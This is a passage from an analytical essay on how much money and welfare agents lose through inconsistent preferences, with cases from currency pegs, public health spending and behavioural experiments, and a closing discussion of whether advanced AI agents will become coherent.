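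Naif could also protect himself by realising that he will change his mind. Laibson shows that a trader with no competitors can't take anything from him in that case. (The academic in Gustafsson's example had no such luck, because foresight led them to pay the dean $20.)

Competition helps less when trading costs something. If several taxi firms compete for the circular traveller, fares fall to the cost of providing a ride, but the traveller still pays for the petrol. In the earlier version of their paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) find that when trading has such costs, Dutch books are plausible only when people misjudge their own future behaviour.

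People can also be left worse off without ending up with less of everything. If Naif starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units, competitive trading leaves him with 3, 2 and 1. The total is still six, but he is worse off by the standards he holds on each of the three days.

Some sellers exploit customers even in a competitive market. *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, by Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, describes lenders who offer a loan that is cheap to repay quickly and expensive to repay slowly. Borrowers who underestimate their future impatience expect to repay quickly but end up repaying slowly. Competition drives the lenders' profits to zero, but these borrowers still borrow too much because they think the loan is cheap.

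In this model, borrowers who are very slightly wrong about their own impatience still greatly underestimate the cost of the loan. This seriously weakens the argument that small errors do little damage. A café that sets its price slightly too high loses almost nothing because nobody chose the shape of its profit curve, but a lender chooses the terms of the loan and can make a small error expensive.

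Others may also gain nothing by warning the victims. Suppose a bank account costs £100 a year to run, and half the customers carelessly run up £60 in hidden fees. Competition pushes the advertised price down to £70, so careless customers pay £130 and careful ones pay £70. An honest rival with no hidden fees would have to charge £100. A customer who learns about the fees would do better to stay, avoid them and pay £70. Laibson calls this the "curse of education". These customers are mainly ignorant of the fees rather than incoherent, but the same incentives would discourage a seller from pointing out an inconsistency.

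An agent that deals with many sellers at once can also lose the protection that a long contract with one seller can give. In *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, Gottlieb and Zhang (2021) prove that when buyers like Naif sign long contracts with firms, the welfare loss from the buyers' impatience vanishes as the contracts get longer, even if the firms have all the bargaining power. But the result fails if the firms can't insist on being the buyer's only supplier. It also fails if they don't know how impatient the buyer is, so an agent can sometimes be better off when others understand its weaknesses.

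A large agent benefits fully from competition when it buys things that many firms sell at a public price. It benefits less when only two banks can handle the deal it wants, and not at all when it sets the price itself and promises to trade with anyone, as a government does when it fixes its exchange rate.

### A government with two policies that conflict

A government that pegs its currency promises to exchange it for foreign money at a fixed rate. To do this, its central bank holds reserves of foreign currency. If the government also pays for its spending by creating money, the peg can't last, because people will keep exchanging the extra money for reserves until none are left. Paul Krugman worked out in 1979 that speculators will buy all the remaining reserves in a single attack, before these exchanges would have used them up. Robert Flood and Peter Garber later simplified his model. *Currency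 Crisis Models* (Danielsson, 2013) gives a version in logarithms that leads to a short formula for the date of the attack.

Let R be the central bank's reserves at the start, valued at the pegged rate, and let D be domestic credit, which is the part of the money supply that reserves don't back. Total money is D + R. Domestic credit grows at a rate μ. People hold less money when interest rates are high, and the number α measures how strongly they respond. In logarithms, the demand for money is

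m − p = −αi

where m is the log of the money supply, p is the log of the price level and i is the interest rate. The model assumes that prices move with the exchange rate and that the interest rate equals the rate at which people expect the currency to lose value. Foreign prices and interest rates stay constant, and drop out.

While people trust the peg, i is zero and the money supply has to stay at D + R. Each extra pound of credit therefore costs the central bank a pound of reserves. If the reserves were gone, only domestic credit would remain, and people would expect the currency to lose value at the rate μ. The log of the price of foreign currency at time t would then be

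ln D + μt + αμ

which economists call the shadow exchange rate. It rises every year, and the attack comes when it reaches the pegged rate, ln(D + R). Solving for that date gives

T = ln(1 + R/D)/μ − α

An attack before T would lose the speculators money, because the currency would be worth more after the peg ended than they had sold it for. If they all waited until after T, the price of foreign currency would jump when the peg ended, and anyone who had bought it a moment before would make an instant profit. Each speculator would therefore try to buy slightly before the others, which would bring the attack back to T.

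Suppose domestic credit is £100 billion and grows by 10% a year, and α is one year.

| | Reserves of £50 billion | Reserves of £100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Years until the attack | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| Reserves left when it comes | £14 billion | £19 billion |
| Extra cost of buying them back if foreign currency becomes 15% dearer | £2.1 billion | £2.9 billion |

Doubling the reserves nearly doubles the time before the attack, but it also leaves more for speculators to take at the end. The amount left is (D + R)(1 − e^(−αμ)), because people want to hold about 9.5% less money once they expect it to lose value. The last row goes beyond the model, which assumes perfect foresight. Under that assumption, the exchange rate doesn't jump on the day of the attack, so speculators pay a fair price and make no immediate profit. In versions with some uncertainty, the currency does fall suddenly when the peg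 breaks.

On these figures, doubling the reserves raises the final loss by only a third, which corresponds to a scaling exponent of about 0.4. The loss therefore falls as a share of reserves, as the absorption view predicts. But each further pound of reserves delays the attack by less. The second £50 billion delays it by 2.9 years, and the government would need another £67 billion to delay it by another 2.9. Creating money more slowly works better. If the government keeps its original £50 billion and halves the growth of credit to 5% a year, the attack comes after 7.1 years.

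A bigger country has no advantage if everything about it is proportionally bigger. With ten times the reserves and ten times the domestic credit, R/D is unchanged and the attack still comes after 3.1 years, but speculators take ten times as much.

Governments do behave like this, and Danielsson describes Argentina as a classic case. Argentina fixed the peso at one dollar in 1991 but never got its budget under control. It defaulted on its debts in December 2001 and gave up the peg the next month, and by the end of 2002 a dollar cost about 3.4 pesos. Teaching notes from Macmillan say that students may ask why a government would persist in something so foolish, and suggest showing them Mexico's money supply in the early 1980s.

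The government has made two commitments that it can't keep together forever, but this isn't a preference cycle, and the government might not even be incoherent. *The Logic of Currency Crises* (Obstfeld, 1994) mentions a model in which a government deliberately runs down its reserves to delay inflation. In another model, separate ministries overspend because none of them considers the whole budget, which is closer to Bales's company board. Either way, the situation easily meets Bales's conditions for exploitation, because the government announces its policies publicly, there is money to be made, and anyone with enough of its currency can take part.

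### Britain in September 1992

Britain joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM) in 1990, promising to keep the pound within a band around a fixed value. The German central bank was holding interest rates high to control inflation after reunification, and the Bank of England's *Operation of monetary policy* (1992) says that membership had in effect forced Britain to do the same. Britain was in recession, with unemployment above 10%. On 16 September 1992, later known as Black Wednesday, the Bank raised interest rates from 10% to 12% and announced a further rise to 15%. People kept selling pounds, and Britain left the ERM that evening.

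According to The Herald, the Bank sold almost $40 billion of foreign currency in August and September, and the reserves went from $18 billion to minus $16 billion. They could fall below zero because the government had borrowed foreign currency to sell. The Treasury's *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered* (2005) gives the official estimate of the loss as £3.3 billion, valued as of February 1994. Central Banking's *Cost of UK's fight to stay in ERM* puts this at $4.9 billion, about an eighth of what the Bank had sold, and says officials compared the actual reserves with what they would have been worth if the Bank had never intervened.

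The figure depends on the dates and exchange rates chosen. The Treasury's *The cost of intervention* (2005) gives $4.19 billion for August 1992 to April 1993. In March 1993, a minister told the House of Lords that nobody could calculate the loss unambiguously (Hansard, 1993). Norman Lamont, the former Chancellor, later objected that intervention is a swap of one currency for another, not a cost, according to The Independent. It is a swap, but a swap at a bad price still loses money. A loss of £3.3 billion was roughly half a percent of Britain's annual output, so the country could absorb it, although it was an enormous sum to lose in a few weeks.

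Krugman's model doesn't explain this crisis well. Michalski (2018), in *Currency crises*, points out that it is hard to blame the events of 1992 on runaway government policy. Obstfeld adds that a modern European government can borrow more reserves when it runs short, so it gives up a peg because defending it has become too painful. Flood, Garber and Kramer (1995), in *Collapsing Exchange Rate Regimes*, similarly criticise the standard model because real central banks don't passively let an attack shrink the money supply.

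Danielsson sets out an alternative. Let g be the gap between the exchange rate the government would like and the one it has promised. The government's loss from defending the peg is (ψg)² if traders expect it to hold, but ((ψ + η)g)² if they expect it to break, because they then demand higher interest rates. ψ measures how much the government minds an overvalued currency, and η how much it minds high interest rates. Giving up the peg brings a fixed loss of credibility, Q. If ψ and η are both 1, g is 10 and Q is 200, the loss from defending is 100 when traders expect the peg to hold and 400 when they expect it to break, so the government keeps the peg in the first case and abandons it in the second.

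Sweden defended its currency peg and then abandoned it within ten weeks. In September 1992 its central bank saved the peg by raising its overnight lending rate to 500% a year. When the attack resumed in November, the bank sold more than 160 billion kronor of foreign currency in six days but made only limited interest rate increases, and then let the currency float. Obstfeld argues that the government had already suffered as much as it could stand, and had less to gain from keeping the peg after Britain and Italy left the ERM.

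The government in Danielsson's alternative model weighs all costs on a single, consistent scale but can still lose a great deal of money to speculators. Britain's losses may therefore have come less from incoherence than from a public promise that no longer matched what the government wanted. Traders found even this mismatch hard to exploit in advance. Obstfeld calculates that a German investor who kept money in one-month sterling deposits from October 1990 until October 1992 earned 1.67% a year in German marks, when leaving it in marks would have earned 9.56%. An investor who had foreseen the collapse would have moved the money sooner.

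## Large budgets spent at inconsistent prices

An agent can waste a large part of its budget by paying different prices for the same thing, even if no one is trying to exploit it as currency traders exploited Britain in 1992. Robert, the hospital administrator who cares only about saving lives, makes this mistake if he pays for the transplant but not the dialysis machine.

### The price implied by a set of choices

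Yudkowsky shows on Arbital that if Robert saves as many people as his budget allows, his choices must fit a single price per life. Suppose he accepts an option that costs $2 million per life and rejects one that costs $500,000. Moving $2 million from the first to the second would save four people instead of one. He can keep making such changes until every option he accepts costs no more per life than every option he rejects, so that some price separates the two groups.

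Many people find it offensive to put a price on a life. Yudkowsky took the example of Robert from a 2000 experiment, in which participants read that Robert could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on other hospital needs. Most were angry with him for even considering the choice. Robert could avoid naming a price by rearranging his spending until he couldn't see how to save anyone else.

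The rule is only approximate when some options are large. Robert might have $4 million left and use it to save eight people, because he can't afford a $5 million option that would save fifteen. This loss comes from the last few million dollars, so it stays roughly the same size as the budget grows and would matter little to a hospital with ten times as much money. Paying inconsistent prices throughout the budget is more serious.

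### An equal split between two programmes

Suppose a health department divides £100 million equally between a programme that saves a life for every £20,000 and one that saves a life for every £2 million. The cheaper programme saves 2,500 people and the more expensive one saves 25. If the department had spent everything on the cheaper programme, it would have saved 5,000 people instead of 2,525. The split loses 2,475 lives, or 49.5% of those the money could have saved. With £1 billion, the same split saves 25,250 people instead of 50,000. The department loses ten times as many lives but the same share, so the scaling exponent is 1.

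Even so, the department has paid an average of only about £40,000 per life, which sounds like good value.

If s is the fraction of the budget that goes to the dearer programme, and c and d are the costs per life of the cheaper and dearer ones, the share lost is

s(1 − c/d)

If the more expensive programme cost £40,000 per life instead of £2 million, the department would lose 25% of the lives it could have saved. If that programme saved nobody, the loss would be 50%. When the price gap is large, the loss therefore depends mostly on how much money goes to the more expensive programme, rather than on how few lives it saves. Even putting 1% of the budget into that programme loses about 1% of the lives, whereas the café that set its price slightly wrong lost almost nothing.

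### When the cheaper programme runs out

The calculation assumes that the cheaper programme can use any amount of money equally well. Suppose instead that only 4,000 people a year need it, so it can spend at most £80 million, and that the department passes any surplus to the other programme. With £100 million, the best plan saves 4,010 people and the equal split still saves 2,525, a loss of 37%. With £160 million, each programme gets £80 million under both plans, so the loss disappears. The department is no more consistent than before, but it can now afford to help everyone who needs the cheaper programme. This is the best case for the view that greater wealth reduces the losses from incoherence.

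More often, returns fall gradually. Suppose the number of people each programme saves grows with the square root of its spending, and the first £1 million saves 400 people in one programme and 40 in the other. If the department has £100 million, the best plan gives about £99 million to the better programme and saves 4,020 people. An equal split saves 3,111, which is about 900 (23%) fewer. With £1 billion, an equal split saves about 2,900 fewer people than the best plan, which is still 23%.

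The scaling exponent is therefore 0.5 if we measure the loss in lives, but still 1 if we measure it in money, because the equal split always achieves what a well-run department could achieve with about 60% of the budget. With diminishing returns, small mistakes again do little harm, because at the best split the last pound does equal good in both programmes.

### Adding new kinds of programme

A department with more money usually funds more kinds of programmes. Suppose its budget grows from £100 million to £1 billion and it divides the money equally among ten programmes, one costing £20,000 per life saved and nine costing £2 million. If returns don't diminish, it saves 5,450 people when it could have saved 50,000, and the share lost rises from 49.5% to 89%. The number of lives lost grows 18-fold while the budget grows tenfold, so the loss scales with the budget raised to a power of about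 1.3. The loss can't outpace the budget for long, because the share lost can't exceed 100%.

New programmes raise the share only if they take money from the cheapest ones. If nine of the ten cost £20,000 per life, the department would lose just under 10%. But the share can also rise when the department changes nothing. Suppose somebody invents a way to save a life for £2,000 and the department ignores it. The department still saves 2,525 people with its £100 million, so nobody is worse off, but it could now have saved 50,000, and the share lost rises to 95%.

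### What life-saving measures cost in practice

Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected published economic analyses of 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States. They revised the estimates where they could to make them comparable, then divided each measure's net cost by the years of life it saved. The median was $42,000 per year of life overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries, and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life.

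An expensive measure does no harm if nobody pays for it, so a wide range of prices doesn't by itself mean that lives are being lost. In 1996, Tengs and John Graham therefore tried to estimate how many years of life were lost under the existing pattern of spending. They used the 185 measures that had national figures and asked experts how fully each was in use. According to Tengs's summary for the think tank NCPA, these measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures first would have saved 1.23 million years, so about 52% of the years that could have been saved were lost.

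In lives, this came to an extra 60,200 a year, according to Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*. Alternatively, the country could have saved as many lives as before for $31.1 billion less. (That is more than the $21.4 billion it was spending, which is possible because some measures save more money than they cost.)

Tengs and Graham found no relationship between how cheap a measure was and how widely it was used. Screening black newborns for sickle cell anaemia cost $236 per year of life saved but reached only 80% of them. Controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved, and Tengs lists it as fully in use. Moving $45,000 from emission controls to screening would reach the remaining babies and give them a total of 192 more years of life, while people near the plants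 would lose a total of about three days.

Even a crude rule for setting priorities can do better than no rule. Tengs examined ten measures that together cost $210 million a year and calculated what the same money would achieve under different priorities.

| How the money is spent | Years of life saved |
|---|---|
| Existing pattern | 7,645 |
| Measures that save the most years first | 8,357 |
| Measures with the lowest total cost first | 8,367 |
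| Measures that affect the most people first | 8,999 |
| Lowest cost per year of life first | 9,325 |

Tengs also repeated the main calculation for the 139 government regulations alone. They cost $4.11 billion and saved 94,000 years of life out of a possible 211,000, a loss of 55%. The full set of measures cost about five times as much and lost about the same share, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.03. These figures provide no evidence that a bigger budget reduces this kind of waste, though they don't compare one agent at two sizes.

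### Objections to the estimates

Heinzerling, a law professor, found that the government had never put 79 of the study's 90 environmental measures into force. Tengs said the study treated only 20 of its 185 measures as entirely unused. The study must therefore have counted at least 59 unissued rules as partly or fully in use, and "moved" money from them that nobody was spending. Tengs replied that firms might have adopted some of the controls voluntarily. Heinzerling doubts that any firm would choose to adopt such expensive controls, which seems right.

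Nobody outside the study can tell how much this inflated the result, because Tengs and Graham didn't publish their assumptions about each measure. The 139 regulations together made up only about a fifth of the total net cost, so imaginary spending probably doesn't explain most of the gain. It does undermine Graham's use of the study. He called the lost lives "statistical murder" and cited them to argue for regulatory reform, but more than half of the possible gain was in medicine. Less than 2% could have come from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rearranging its own spending.

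The costs are also uncertain. The 1995 list includes two estimates for controlling arsenic at glass plants, $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life. Treating these as two separate measures would make spending look inconsistent when only the estimates differ. Even without duplicates, uncertainty exaggerates the possible gain, because the measures that look cheapest tend to be those whose costs are underestimated.

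The measures don't all have the same benefits. Controlling toxins also prevents non-fatal illness and protects wildlife, but the study counted neither. It discounted future benefits by 5% a year, so a year of life 42 years from now counted as about an eighth of a year. This makes preventing cancer look expensive, because cancers often appear decades after the exposure that caused them.

Valuing some benefits more than others is coherent only at a constant ratio, as with Robert's patients. In Yudkowsky's example of a changing ratio, Alice starts with eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and another orange for three apples. She ends up with an orange and five apples, a loss of three apples however much she likes oranges. By the same reasoning, a government could consistently choose the phosphorus controls over the screening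 only if it valued a year of life near the plants about 23,000 times as highly as a year of a newborn's life, which probably nobody would defend. But if two measures differ in cost by a factor of two or three, their other benefits could easily explain the difference.

Another objection is that a country isn't a single agent. Different agencies follow different laws, which different groups of voters may have wanted. For example, Arnold & Porter's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) explains that the Clean Air Act directs the EPA to set air pollution rules without weighing industry's costs against the monetary value of better health. A hospital with a fixed budget has to weigh costs against health benefits.

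A single agency can also change its methods when the government changes. Under President Biden, the EPA estimated that each dollar spent reducing fine particles in the air could bring up to $77 in health benefits, Newsday reports. In January 2026, the agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health effects of fine particles and ozone, according to GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026). The EPA considers the estimates too uncertain, and its administrator told critics it would still consider lives saved, ABC News (2026) reports.

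If every agency does exactly what its own voters and laws require, perhaps nobody has been incoherent. But the money still saves fewer people than it could, much as a company board can have circular preferences even when each director's preferences are consistent.

### New drugs in England

A more recent study of a single health service, *Population-health impact of new drugs* (Naci, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), examined 183 drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. NICE advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments to fund. The study measured benefits in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. Using sales figures and NICE's appraisals, it estimated that 19.8 million patients gained 3.75 million QALYs at an extra cost of £75.1 billion, or about £20,000 per QALY.

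The Department of Health and Social Care estimates that the NHS gains a QALY for every £15,000 it spends on existing services. At that price, £75.1 billion would have bought 5 million QALYs. Paying for the new drugs therefore left patients with about 1.25 million fewer QALYs overall, a loss of a quarter of what the money could have achieved. This result depends heavily on the £15,000 figure, and the loss would disappear if existing services cost £20,000 per QALY. The researchers also compared the drugs with existing services in general and, as Euronews (2024) notes, didn't link the lost QALYs to any specific care.

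NICE's usual limit was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. At the top of that range, it was willing to pay twice as much for a health gain from a new drug as the NHS typically spends on the same gain elsewhere (Naci, 2026). In April 2026 the limit rose to between £25,000 and £35,000, following a trade deal with the United States (BMJ Group). NICE expects this to add three to five recommendations a year. The government has promised to raise spending on innovative medicines from about 0.3% of GDP to 0.6% over ten years, according to an official answer in Parallel Parliament's *Drugs*. If the NHS spends more on new drugs and pays more per QALY for them, while the cost per QALY of existing services stays the same, the health lost by funding the drugs instead of those services will grow faster than the spending.

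But the government may be buying more than health. The deal exempts British drug exports from American tariffs for three years, and ABPI's *Time to emphasise the economics in health economics* argues that critics overlook the wider economy. ABPI represents the drug industry, so it has an interest in the answer, but its argument is fair. Paying extra for drugs is inconsistent only if the government could have got the same health and economic benefits for less.

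### Whether higher stakes bring more care

*Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people reason more carefully when a mistake is expensive. Each of 1,236 students in Nairobi answered two questions for no bonus and then two questions of a different type for a possible bonus. The bonus was either $1.30 or $130, assigned at random, and the larger sum was more than the typical student's monthly income.

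The questions tested four common errors. In one, 1% of the women who attend a screening have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is

0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%

but most people give a much higher figure because they neglect how rare the cancer is. Another question asks the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The tempting answer is 10 and the correct one is 5. A third problem involves choosing which cards to turn over to check whether a rule is true. The fourth tests anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate.

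| Task | Extra time with the large bonus | Correct, small bonus | Correct, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick questions (bat and ball) | 35% | 38% | 48% |
| Rare conditions, given as percentages | 47% | 11% | 8% |
| Rare conditions, given as numbers of people | 52% | 25% | about 33% |
| Card problem, abstract version | 30% | 19% | 14% |
| Card problem, about under-age drinking | 28% | 59% | 62% |

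Overall, students spent 39% longer on each question when they could win the large bonus, but only the improvement on the trick questions was statistically significant. Anchoring was just as strong as before, although students spent 24% longer on those questions. The researchers had asked 68 people, mostly experimental economists, to predict the results. On average, the forecasters expected the large bonus to improve performance by about 25% over the small one.

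When the bonus rose a hundredfold, from $1.30 to $130, the chance of missing it on the trick questions fell from 62% to 52%. The amount the average student missed out on still grew 84-fold, from about 81 cents to about $68, even though this was the task where the extra care helped most.

These tasks measure reasoning errors in general, not all of which are incoherent. Someone who accepts the breast cancer figures and still answers 80% holds conflicting beliefs, but getting the price of the ball wrong is just a mistake. Enke and colleagues found that an extra minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers, and they suspect that most people lacked the right way to look at the problem rather than motivation. The students also worked alone, whereas a hospital with a large budget can hire a statistician who knows the right approach.

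But expertise doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Every measure in the 1995 study came from a published economic analysis, yet a year later Tengs and Graham found no link between a measure's value for money and its use.

### Who bears the loss

Suppose a foundation with £100 billion spends £100 million of it on the equal split between the £20,000 and £2 million programmes. It could have saved the same 2,525 people through the cheaper programme for £50.5 million, so it has wasted £49.5 million. That is about 0.05% of its wealth, so it can easily carry on. But another 2,475 people die whom it could have saved with the wasted money.

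Averaging the NHS loss also hides large differences between patients. Some gained years from the new drugs and others lost years because the money wasn't available for their care, but 1.25 million QALYs spread over roughly 55 million people in England is only about eight days of healthy life each over two decades. Unlike a patient who receives a new cancer drug, someone whose illness a better-funded clinic would have caught earlier may never know they were affected.

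In the experiments on preference reversals, most people stopped contradicting themselves after losing their own money a few times. The people who decide how the foundation and the health service spend money don't learn this way, because other people bear the losses, often without knowing it.

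## When an inconsistency is worth removing

The health department that splits its budget equally between two programmes could save far more people by comparing them and changing how it divides the money. With thousands of lives at stake, that work is worth doing. But removing an inconsistency always takes some time or money, and an agent may do better to leave it alone if it does very little harm.

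### Comparing the saving with the cost

Suppose a firm has two purchasing rules that conflict. Staff pay extra for next-day delivery of parts under one rule, then pay a warehouse to hold the same parts until the end of the month under the other. The conflict wastes an average of 50p an order. A consultant would charge £5,000 to reconcile the rules, and the firm would then spend £600 a year keeping them consistent as suppliers change their terms.

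If a repair costs C at the start and m a year after that, and saves s on each of n decisions a year, it has paid for itself after T years when

snT > C + mT

| Orders a year | Saving a year | Saving after upkeep | Time to recover the £5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | £500 | −£100 | Never |
| 10,000 | £5,000 | £4,400 | About 14 months |
| 10 million | £5 million | About £5 million | About 9 hours |

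A workshop with 1,000 orders a year should keep its conflicting rules even if a consultant would fix them for free, because maintaining the fix would cost more than the conflict does. A retailer with ten million orders a year would recover the consultant's usual fee on the first day.

Omohundro bases his prediction about growing systems on this kind of arithmetic. An agent spends resources on an improvement once and benefits from it for the rest of its life, so he expects systems to look for improvements and make them quickly. A growing firm may still do better to wait. If it can earn interest at a rate r, putting off the repair for a year saves m + rC and costs sn, so it should make the repair when sn first exceeds m + rC. At 5% interest, m + rC is £850 a year, which sn reaches at 1,700 orders a year. A workshop that expects to have 10,000 orders a year eventually should therefore leave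 the flaw alone until its orders reach 1,700 a year.

A repair can also be worth making even if it improves very few decisions, provided the stakes are high. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, gives the example of Israel's Iron Dome missile-defence system, which used two $50,000 interceptors to stop each incoming missile. Some of those missiles would have landed harmlessly in fields, so the control software had to weigh the expected harm against the cost of firing. Because a needless interception wastes $100,000 and a wrongly ignored missile may kill people, the designers have a strong reason to make the system's choices consistent.

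Size helps only if one repair covers many decisions. If the retailer's ten million orders come from 10,000 branches, and each branch needs its own consultant to fix its own conflicting rules, then every branch is in the same position as the workshop, and none of the repairs is worth making.

### How much loss can remain

Let F be the yearly cost of a repair, including interest (£850 in this example). An agent that repairs every flaw costing more than F a year is left with flaws that cost at most F each. If N flaws remain, they cost at most NF in total, so the share lost is at most NF/W.

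| Resources | Remaining flaws | Most they can cost a year | Share of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | 20 | £17,000 | 1.7% |
| £1 billion | 2,000 | £1.7 million | 0.17% |
| £1 billion | 20,000 | £17 million | 1.7% |

The share therefore falls as the agent gets richer, unless the number of flaws grows as fast as its resources. Repairs also cost money, but at most F each, so losses and repair costs together can't exceed F times the total number of flaws, repaired or not.

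This is the best general argument that wealth makes incoherence cheaper, and it doesn't require the agent to become perfectly coherent. But the number of flaws, N, and the cost of a repair, F, may both grow with wealth, W. If N grows in proportion to W^c and F in proportion to W^d, the limit grows in proportion to W^(c+d), and the argument works only if c + d is below 1. An agent that ranks a fixed percentage of pairs of options backwards has about a hundred times as many backwards pairs when it considers ten times as many options. If the number of options grows in proportion to the square root of its wealth, c is 1, and the limit no longer falls as a share of resources.

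Searching for flaws can also cost an agent a larger share of its wealth as it grows. In the invented example, a £1 billion target has a hundred flaws worth exploiting, from which exploiters could take £10 million. If the target searched for the flaws itself at the same prices, it would pay £1,000 for the easiest, £100,000 for the hardest and £5.05 million in all. That is worth paying, especially if the exploiters would otherwise return every year, but it is 0.5% of the target's wealth. A £100 million target could find its ten flaws for £55,000, or about 0.06% of its wealth.

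### Flaws that people can see

Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that an advanced agent will have removed any inconsistency that people could predict and would think worth noticing. If people can predict that an agent will waste money, a more capable agent can predict it too, and a flaw large enough for people to care about will waste enough of the agent's money to be worth removing. The agent needn't know about axioms or money pumps, because it only has to notice, for example, that it spent $150 on taxis and ended up where it started.

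He doesn't claim that such an agent will be perfectly coherent, because that would take too much computing. Suppose somebody asks an agent how likely a mathematical statement is to be true, and it gives a low figure. They then ask how likely it is that this statement and a second one are both true. The second statement is a useful step towards proving the first, so the agent now sees how a proof might go and gives a higher figure. Its answers conflict, because two statements can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone. To rule out every conflict of this kind, the agent would have to think of all the useful steps beforehand.

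The weak point in Yudkowsky's argument is the link between the inconsistencies people notice and those that cost the agent money. Psychologists have noticed many inconsistencies in human choices, but Arkes and colleagues found hardly any evidence that these made people poorer. The café with two managers charges obviously inconsistent prices, but they cost it only a quarter of one percent of its profit. Yudkowsky's claim is more convincing for an agent that can repair itself almost for free, because then even a tiny loss justifies the repair.

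Besides harmless inconsistencies, he allows for another exception. Developers might build a powerful system by running a fixed set of algorithms with enormous computing power, and then prevent it from modifying itself. Such a system could remain predictably incoherent, however much it lost as a result.

AI Impacts sets four conditions for an agent to reform itself, which concern the size of the loss and whether the agent can detect the flaw, wants to remove it and is able to. The formula for the purchasing rules covers only the size of the loss and assumes the other three conditions are met.

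Detection may be the hardest of these, since a flaw can lie in how all of an agent's preferences fit together, and the agent may have no clear record of them. Suppose an audit costs £200,000 and has a one in ten chance of finding the conflict between the purchasing rules. The retailer should pay for it, because it can expect to save about £500,000 in the first year alone. The firm with 10,000 orders shouldn't, although paying £5,000 to fix the conflict would be worthwhile if somebody pointed it out.

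Someone else, such as an AI system's creators, could also make the repair. Katja Grace, the AI Impacts page's main author, points out that they would do so to bring the system's preferences closer to their own. This makes the system more coherent only if their preferences are more coherent than the system's. She expects reformed agents to resemble their old selves. An agent that would trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red ball will probably settle on a fixed rate of about twelve, and is unlikely to develop a completely new desire.

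### Other uses for the effort

Bales objects that work on consistency takes effort away from other improvements that might help an agent more, such as learning about finance. Suppose that spending £5,000 to fix an inconsistency saves £1,000 a year, while spending £5,000 on market research earns £3,000 a year. An agent that can afford only one should choose the research, but an agent with £10,000 can do both. Bales accepts that this tradeoff might disappear if developers put enough effort into a system to improve everything at once, but he doubts they will do so.

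Omohundro's own principles lead to much the same limit. He argues that a rational system divides its resources so that a little more would do equal good in every part. An agent should therefore stop removing inconsistencies once spending more resources on them would do less good than spending those resources elsewhere, even if many inconsistencies remain.

Full consistency may also be impossible to compute. Omohundro describes an agent that receives one of S possible observations at each step and then takes one of A possible actions. To find the best action by a straightforward search over N steps, it needs a number of calculations roughly proportional to

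N × S^N × A^N

With ten observations, ten actions and ten steps, this comes to 10²¹. A computer a thousand times as fast could plan eleven steps ahead in the same time, but not twelve. An agent that relies on this kind of search therefore gets closer to the ideal very slowly as its resources grow.

Some researchers conclude that no agent could even behave as if it maximised expected utility, because behaving that way would amount to solving the same impossible problem. Bales thinks this goes too far. An agent can describe the world more coarsely, which makes the calculation manageable but loses detail, or it can use a shortcut that gives nearly the same answers. It can also remove a particular flaw without solving the whole problem. A hundred options contain 161,700 sets of three, which a computer can check for cycles in a moment, and the traveller only needs to add up three fares.

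### When a repaired successor disagrees with its maker

An agent that can't easily change itself might build a successor with more consistent preferences. Bales argues that this can leave the maker worse off by its own standards. Suppose the taxi traveller writes a program to book their journeys. A program with all three of their preferences would book rides forever, so they give it a consistent ranking of San Jose first, San Francisco second and Berkeley last. When the traveller is in Berkeley, the program may pay for a ride to San Jose. But the traveller prefers Berkeley to San Jose, so they have paid to be somewhere they like less. Any other consistent ranking would also go against at least one of their preferences.

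This cost is probably smaller than the cost of the cycle, if the cycle would actually occur. The program might book one unwanted ride, while the traveller's own preferences would lead them to pay for three rides every lap and give them no reason to stop. But if nobody is ever likely to offer the full set of rides, the traveller loses nothing by keeping the cyclic preferences and could lose $50 by removing them. The argument also assumes that the maker cares about what its successor brings about, not only about its own choices.

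### Coherence at the expense of accuracy

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that agents with limited time and computing power often have to choose between being consistent and being right. One of his examples is a person buying a car. They could simply take the cheapest automatic, which is perfectly consistent but may get them a very unsafe car. A better rule is to ignore price differences under $1,000 and take the safer car in those cases. Suppose the dealer has these three automatics:

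| Car | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| C | $17,800 | 1 star |

Car A costs only $400 more than car B, so a buyer ignores the difference and takes A because it's safer. For the same reason, they take B over car C, which is $800 cheaper. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, which is too much to ignore, so they take C over A. Their preferences form a cycle, although they choose better cars than someone who looks only at price.

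A third rule avoids both problems. Suppose the buyer decides that each star is worth $500 and subtracts the value of a car's stars from its price. The adjusted prices of A, B and C are then $17,000, $17,350 and $17,300, so A is best, C is second and B is last. This rule is consistent and takes everything into account, but the buyer has to know what a star is worth and look up every car's rating. Thorstad replies that agents often lack the resources to consider all the available information. This is surely true of a person comparing hundreds of cars on dozens of features, but less true of a car-rental company with a team of analysts, so greater resources may weaken the conflict between consistency and good decisions.

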